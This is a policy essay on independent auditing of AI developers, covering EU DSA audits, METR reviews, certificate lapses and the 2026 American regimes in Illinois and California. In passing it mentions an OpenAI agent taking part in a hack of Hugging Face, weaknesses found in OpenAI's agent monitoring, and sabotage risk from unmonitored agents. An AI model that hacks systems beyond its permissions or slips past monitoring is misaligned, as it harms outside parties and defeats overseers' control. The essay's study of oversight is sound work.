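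These reviews also differed in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A headline saying that METR had reviewed Anthropic's report would be accurate for both this review and the eleven-week project, despite that difference.

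### The audits of large platforms in Europe

The largest published set of audits of algorithmic systems probably covers social media, online shops and search engines. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service meets its duties on matters such as removing illegal content, explaining its recommendation algorithms, and assessing the risks it poses to society.

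The first reports appeared in late 2024. They covered 19 services and 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. The big accounting firms did most of the audits, while the consultancy FTI audited X and the start-up Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Auditors gave 18 of the 19 services a negative overall opinion, according to *From regulation to reality* in the magazine Compact. KPMG publishes Compact and carries out some of these audits.

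The figure sounds worse than it is, because failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A service with a 98% chance of meeting each of 178 independent obligations would have only about a 3% chance of meeting them all. The conclusions on individual obligations are much more informative than the overall opinion.

Auditors chosen and paid by the platforms were willing to fail them, which is encouraging, but they seem to have been more timid where they had to use their judgment. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), a researcher's reading of most of the audit reports, criticises auditors for leaving gaps, being reluctant to interpret the law, and failing to assess risks to society meaningfully, especially those from recommendation algorithms. Some platforms had also defined their own compliance benchmarks, which creates the same problem as judging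 a developer against its own safety framework.

A platform that receives a negative audit opinion has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X's auditor, FTI, had been more critical than other auditors, including on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, and X replaced it with BDO for the next round. The Observatory sees the change as a substitute for working on the recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but nothing in the law prevents a platform from dropping an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

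The second round of audits, in late 2025, covered 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Content moderation obligations drew the most negative conclusions. The Observatory questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, but it had opened the investigation into X before the first audit reports existed.

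Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, notes that people have long doubted the data that platforms publish about themselves and have called for someone to verify it. The audits are an attempt to verify it. So far, they appear better at finding formal duties that platforms have missed than at judging whether an algorithm harms people.

### After a bad finding

After a bad finding, the first question is how quickly the company must act. If an assessor finds that nobody monitors a group of AI agents with access to the company's model weights, the company should cut off that access the same day. It can then have perhaps 90 days to build proper monitoring. The company can take longer to fix a flaw in its paperwork.

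The assessor should test the repair herself, using new staged actions, because the engineers will have studied the old ones. When METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

When an assessor finds a danger to people outside the company, it should notify the regulator at the same time as the company's board. Otherwise managers could withhold the finding until after a launch. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body must tell the authority that designated it whenever it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate. It must also inform other notified bodies, so a company can't quietly take a rejected system to a more lenient body.

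If the fault remains after the deadline, the assessor should suspend the certificate. The AI Act requires a notified body to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The provider can appeal. The international rules for certifiers of management systems treat a suspended certificate as temporarily invalid. A suspension normally lasts no more than six months, after which the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

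The effect of losing a certificate depends on who requires it. A company that loses a compulsory certificate can't legally sell the product, but a developer that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can keep operating and may lose a few cautious customers. The certifier also loses the client's fees when it withdraws a certificate, so supervisors should compare how often certifiers suspend certificates and look closely at those that never do.

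### When the model changes

Certificates issued under the AI Act can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and four for the other high-risk uses, far longer than most models stay the same. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the provider may plan certain changes and have them assessed at the start. This suits a medical device that learns from new scans within fixed limits. It would suit a frontier developer less well, because nobody can list in advance what its next model will be able to do.

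METR's May review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Changes outside the model can also affect whether a conclusion still applies. In the 2026 sabotage report, Anthropic argued, in part, that its models would have little chance to sabotage other AI developers. METR wanted the report to state that this would no longer hold if another major developer began using Claude on a large scale.

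To make findings lapse automatically, as Brundage and colleagues propose, an assessor can write such conditions into the certificate:

*This conclusion covers the model with the attached fingerprint, used with the filters we tested. It lapses if the company changes either of them, gives the model's agents new permissions, or fails our weekly test, and in any case on 1 June 2027.*

Passing the automatic tests should be enough to renew a certificate after a minor update, because companies would rarely have a valid one if every minor update voided it. The assessor, not the company, should decide which updates are minor. The assessor should also post the certificate's current status on its own website, because a company can keep showing customers a PDF long after the certificate has lapsed.

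### What people think a certificate means

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit covers and what the public thinks it covers. A clean audit means the auditor has reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that the accounts contain no major errors. Many people take it to mean that the company is financially healthy and honest, but a company with accurate accounts can go bankrupt a month later.

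The gap is likely to be wider in AI. A customer who hears that a developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may conclude that someone has tested its chatbot and found it safe, but the certifier assessed only how the company manages its work. The rules for certifiers are meant to prevent this mistake by forbidding clients to put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging. A chatbot has no packaging, so certifiers will have to decide whether a badge next to the chat window breaks the rule.

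Europe's CE mark may confuse buyers. High-risk AI systems will have to carry it, and many buyers will assume that an official has approved the product. For hiring software, the mark will normally mean that the company assessed itself. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the mark, but few people know to look for it.

Plain wording would help. A certificate could begin:

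*We checked how this company manages its AI work. We did not test whether its chatbot gives safe answers. The company chose and paid us.*

The certifier could then show the text to 20 ordinary customers and ask them what it had checked. If most answered that the chatbot was safe, the certifier would need to rewrite the certificate.

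## How the American audit rules of 2026 measure up

In 2026 the United States gained three sets of rules for outside audits of AI developers: a voluntary White House accord, a mandatory yearly audit in Illinois, and a California system for approving auditors. None appears to have produced an audit by early December, so their terms are the only basis for judging them. Each protects the evidence at only some of the eight stages where a company can shape it.

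### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, are not among them. The accord is two pages long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

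1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
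4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The rules are good in outline. They require the auditor to decide whether monitoring works, which means testing it rather than just confirming that a policy exists. The controls cover training as well as the finished model, so an auditor could catch problems that a test just before release would miss. The auditor can also report bad news to independent directors, which Andersen's staff failed to do at Enron.

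The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls, oddly, a month before the deadline for settling the standards they will presumably apply.

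The biggest gap is in the third layer. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do it, but she is right about the gap. A developer would keep its promise whether it gave a team of ten the same access as its employees for six months or paid the consultancy that designed its controls to spend a week reading the manual.

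The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the firms being assessed will write the criteria. In Mascellino's summary of the four commitments, none requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

Supporters prefer cooperation to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised that approach at the signing. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The best argument for the accord is probably speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have an outside auditor a year before the first compulsory audit in Illinois. The vague wording also has some merit while nobody knows what a good AI audit looks like, because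 the companies can try different methods and legislators can copy the best. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

A critic could argue that the companies have promised very little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices, as it did with Facebook, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to hire "an independent auditor" because nobody has defined the term.

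Less than four weeks before the deadline, none of the six companies appears to have publicly named an auditor for the accord. Anthropic could name METR, SecureBio or Accenture, which it already works with. The original text accepts an "auditor or evaluator", but the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions only an auditor. METR has been careful not to call its own work auditing. Anthropic would be paying its auditor if it chose Accenture, while METR takes no fee but has only a few people to spare. In January, readers will need to know the scope and contract terms as well as the auditor's name, because the name alone will tell them very little.

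### Who must be audited in Illinois

Of the frontier AI laws in Illinois, California and New York, only the Illinois law requires an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, and the law firm Cooley confirms that the California and New York laws do not require audits.

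Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets that definition, it must hire an independent auditor every year. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

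The revenue limit spares small firms an expensive audit, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up with no products, which could train an equally dangerous model. The act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. An auditor wouldn't check whether a model gives bad medical advice to thousands of people one at a time.

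### What the Illinois auditor judges

The auditor must decide whether the company has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. Much of that section requires the company to write its own safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds, protecting model weights, using outside evaluators, and managing the risks of models it uses internally.

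This gives a company the same reason to be vague as California's SB 53 does. If it promised only to "consider third-party testing where appropriate" and then decided against testing, the auditor would have to report that the company had complied. The company can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Other duties in the same section give the company less discretion. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and normally send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. The auditor examines this section, so she can compare the company's public statements with its internal documents.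 She might have to consider a difference like the one at Anthropic, which said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research while its private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times.

This could be the most valuable part of the audit, because the company chooses its own thresholds but doesn't control the facts. However, the act doesn't require the auditor to run her own tests on the models, and a firm that wanted to limit its work could interpret "compliance" as something to check only in documents.

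### Independence and access in Illinois

The company chooses and pays the auditor. It may not hire one if either "has a financial interest in the other party", and it may not "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results".

These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer or that the developer has invested in. It is much less clear whether they exclude a firm that earned, say, $50 million advising the developer last year. A consulting contract might count as a financial interest, but the act expressly allows payment for services, and it has no list of banned consulting work like the one Congress drew up after Enron. Accenture would be an interesting case, since it and Anthropic each plan to invest heavily in their joint evaluation work. The exclusion applies to the audit firm, not its individual staff. If a team member owns shares in the developer, the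 report must disclose the conflict, but the act doesn't expressly remove that person from the audit.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Nobody licenses the auditor or inspects her work. The state has no procedure for rejecting a weak auditor before the audit, though the attorney general might argue afterwards that a sham audit didn't satisfy the law.

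The act's strongest feature is the access it gives auditors. The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations", including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. This is much better than the "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, because it ties access to the auditor's job. An auditor who has to check a claim about internal agents could demand the agents' logs.

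In return, the company may impose security rules. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict her from taking notes, making copies or keeping anything. These limits are reasonable for model weights or details of how to make a weapon. If the company applied them to the whole audit, an inspector would have no file to check. The act requires the company to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but it has no similar rule for the evidence behind the report.

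The act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't protect employees who speak to a private auditor. California's SB 53 has the same gap. An engineer who told the auditor about a skipped review would be protected only if another law applied.

### Redactions in Illinois

The audit report must state whether the company complied, describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose conflicts of interest and explain the method. The lead auditor signs it. Brundage and colleagues asked for much the same contents. Someone with the full report would learn a good deal about the company's compliance and how it was audited.

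Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

The act lets the state's emergency management agency and attorney general see the report on request, but again "with redactions", and gives them no express right to the unredacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the two offices hold from public records requests, so the legislators evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes. They might do so by asking the company, or through a court during a lawsuit. But the attorney general needs a reason to sue, and that reason may be in the redacted text.

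Suppose the auditor finds that nobody monitors the research division's agents, which can reach the model weights. The company could reasonably argue that publishing this would help attackers, at least until it fixed the fault. The most alarming findings are therefore the easiest to justify cutting. Removing the overall conclusion on compliance would be much harder to justify, so the public should at least learn whether the company passed.

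METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how an assessor can reduce this problem by reading the full text and telling the public whether the redactions are justified. The Illinois act doesn't require the auditor to do that. The company redacts the report after she delivers it, and nobody is assigned to check the redactions. A short amendment would be enough to give the attorney general the full report. In the meantime, an auditor could write into her contract that she will publish her opinion of the redactions.

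### Penalties and the federal alternative

Only the attorney general can seek the act's main penalties, which cover failures such as skipping the audit or breaking the company's own framework. These penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) would cost roughly the same amount. A developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more than one that did it properly, so bad publicity is likely to be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

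An honest adverse report could be worse for the company than the fine for having no report. The law firm Cooley warns clients that an audit may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but an auditor should watch for companies that hold their frankest safety discussions through lawyers and then refuse to disclose them to the auditor.

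From 2027, large developers must also file yearly disclosure statements, and the emergency management agency can itself fine them $1,000 a day for a missing statement or for false information they fail to correct. They must also share the cost of administering the act. Illinois has therefore already created a compulsory levy on frontier developers, but the money covers the state's own expenses, and each company still pays its auditor directly.

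A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following federal rules instead, if the state judges them at least substantially equivalent. To qualify, those rules would have to require independent audits. The White House accord almost certainly doesn't qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

### California's auditors and verifiers

California, by contrast, has regulated AI auditors without requiring any audits. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors.

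SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an assessor can gain and lose designation as an IVO. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an applicant to show its qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods it will use. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO after considering matters such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation, false statements and cybersecurity lapses. Before it settles the criteria, it must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

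A company may pay the IVO that assesses it, but only at "reasonable market rates", and the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed". This goes further than Illinois does, since an assessor can depend on a company without owning any of it. But the law only sets out what the agency must consider, so how strict it is in practice will depend on the rules the agency writes.

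METR's recent investigation into an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face shows how hard those rules will be to write. According to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR took no fee, but it could hardly have done the work unpaid without OpenAI's help. A strict reading of "no operational dependence" might disqualify METR, while a loose reading would let a company control an assessor by threatening to cut off its credits. Prepaid credits would remove that threat, but they wouldn't address the concern about using a model to investigate a closely related one.

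Companies don't have to hire an IVO, and the legal reward for doing so is small. An early version of the bill offered a much bigger one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to overcome that presumption. In the final law, having been audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and a jury can decide how much weight the audit deserves.

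Dropping the presumption was probably wise. The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, which the final law lacks, but an equally strong reason to seek the easiest certifier. Nobody yet knows how to tell a weak certificate from a strong one, and a weak one could have made it harder for victims to win compensation.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. The state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A team that measures whether a model can help make a pathogen may therefore fall outside the rule, even if people call its members auditors.

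According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must turn down work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. During an audit, the auditor may not seek a job with the company being audited. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final law does not mention this. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements, and complaints against accountants go to their own licensing board, which knows a lot about independence but probably little about testing AI.

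### Who wanted the Californian laws

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, the group that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. The California Senate page of the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework, and notes that the governor's expert panel made establishing third-party evaluations of AI one of its main recommendations. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. OpenAI gives up little by supporting a scheme it is free to ignore, but its call for mandatory rules goes further.

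The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing. In its letter on SB 813, BSA welcomed the amendments of 24 August, which removed a planned state AI commission and the instruction to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but still called a Californian framework for IVOs premature. BSA's members include companies that might face such audits, but the British government, which wants its assurance industry to grow, reached a similar view about accrediting firms too early.

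The August amendments weakened the law in one important way. A California Assembly analysis of the earlier text defines one kind of audit as an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". Under the final law, the agency decides who may verify an AI system but no longer has to decide how safe the system should be.

### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia has chosen to study independent verification. Connecticut's voluntary pilot is small, but the state sets the safety outcomes, which California declined to do. The pilot could provide the first evidence of whether officials can write outcomes precise enough for an outsider to check, and whether any company will volunteer for an assessment it might fail.

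The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have licensed private assessors judge companies against outcomes set by the government. On paper this is a better design than any of the three regimes, because the company would control neither the criteria nor the assessor's licence. But it is only a draft, and its sponsors will have to start again when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

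The draft also relies on the federal AI standards centre to set the outcomes. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff now have that informal line to the White House. If the White House can pressure the centre, it could get an outcome softened for a company it likes or tightened for one it is fighting. A fixed term for the centre's head and a public record of every change to the outcomes would make that harder.

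### Would competing verifiers race to the bottom?

The most serious objection to the IVO model is that verifiers will compete for clients by being lenient, as credit rating agencies and Gujarat's pollution auditors appear to have done. Gujarat's auditors needed official certificates, so a licence alone doesn't prevent this.

Supporters of the model reply that the government would set the required outcome, so verifiers couldn't lower it to win business. They would compete to find cheaper and better ways of measuring it, and the government could revoke the licence of any that cheated. A single official tester might be slow, short of money or open to political pressure, and would have no rival to expose its mistakes.

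This answers part of the objection well. If the state has set no outcome, verifiers can compete by accepting more danger. An official limit stops that, but they can still compete by using easier tests. Suppose the state requires safeguards to stop 90% of attacks. One verifier writes new attacks and finds that a model stops 80%. Another uses last year's well-known attacks, which the developer has had time to block, and finds that it stops 95%. Neither has lied or changed the limit, but the developer will hire the second one next year, which puts pressure on the first to make its tests easier.

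To stop this, the licensing agency has to compare the verifiers. It could give each of them the same model, with weaknesses the agency already knows about, and publish how many each one finds. For many kinds of test, federal rules similarly require American medical laboratories to analyse samples from an outside programme, which compares their answers with the expected ones. A verifier that found three of ten planted weaknesses would have trouble showing that its certificates are reliable. The verifiers should not know which job is the check, or they will assign their best people to it.

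SB 813 doesn't require anything like this. It lets applicants propose their own methods, doesn't require the state to set outcomes, and includes no fee to fund rechecks of their work. The supporters' reply therefore fits Connecticut and the draft federal bill much better than it fits California. For now, certificates have little legal value, which limits the damage because developers have less reason to shop around for one. If insurers or large customers start to demand a Californian certificate, that incentive will grow quickly, and the agency should have its comparisons ready before then.

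### Government testing behind closed doors

Government testing is another way to avoid competition. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on government testing of frontier models before release. According to CGTN (2026), the order also required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

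The government doesn't appear to have published the framework for the tests. Without it, outsiders can't tell which models the government examines, how much time and access its testers get, or what happens when a model does badly.

The test questions have to stay secret, but the government could publish the rules for testing without helping anyone pass. It could say that it tests every model above a certain size, that its staff have at least 20 working days with a version without safeguards, and that a named official decides what to do about a bad result.

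A government tester does not depend on the developer for fees, but it can have political reasons to be lenient, and a secret framework makes those reasons hard to detect. A customer can learn almost nothing from a developer's announcement that its model "completed government testing" until somebody publishes what the testing involved.

### The three regimes stage by stage

| Stage | White House accord | Illinois act | California's two laws |
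|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether an assessment happens** | Six companies have promised one | Compulsory every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | Voluntary |
| **Criteria** | The companies set standards together | The act's duties, including the company's own framework | State law for covered audits; IVOs propose their own methods |
| **Choice and pay** | Left to the company; no definition of independence | Company chooses and pays; no financial interest, no payment by result | Company chooses and pays; no payment by result; wider rules on conflicts |
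| **Licence** | None | None, but the auditor must be competent | Designation of IVOs, with rules due by 2028; compulsory register of auditors from 2029 |
| **Access and scope** | Not defined | All materials reasonably necessary, subject to security rules | SB 813 gives no right of access |
| **Records** | Not defined | Company must keep the full report, but may stop the auditor from keeping notes | An IVO with poor documentation can lose its designation |
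| **Tests** | Auditor must judge whether the controls work | No express duty to test models | IVO must show it can assess a system's risks |
| **Report** | Goes to a board committee | Public and state get a version that the company has redacted | SB 813 requires a yearly report on the IVO's methods, not on its findings about companies |

Suppose a developer monitors its coding agents well but doesn't monitor its research agents, and wants to hide the gap. In 2027, with only the accord to comply with, it could hire a friendly firm, limit the audit to coding agents, and truthfully announce that an independent auditor had found its controls effective. Its directors might ask about the research division, if they knew enough to do so.

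The Illinois act would make this harder in 2028. The auditor could demand whatever she reasonably needed to check the company's framework and its public statements about risk, and a claim to monitor "all our agents" would give her good reason to ask about research. The developer could best protect itself by removing the word "all" before the audit. If she found the gap anyway, the developer could redact the details on security grounds, and the attorney general would receive the same redacted version as everyone else.

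The Californian laws would help mainly by making it easier to remove an auditor who is careless or defers to the developer. They wouldn't require the developer to hire an IVO, and SB 813 wouldn't require it to publish the result if it did. The two states' laws would work better together. Illinois could treat designation as a Californian IVO as evidence that an auditor is competent, and California's agency could reread a few Illinois audits each year to check the work of firms it had approved. The agency would need the full reports, and auditors would have to be allowed to keep their notes.
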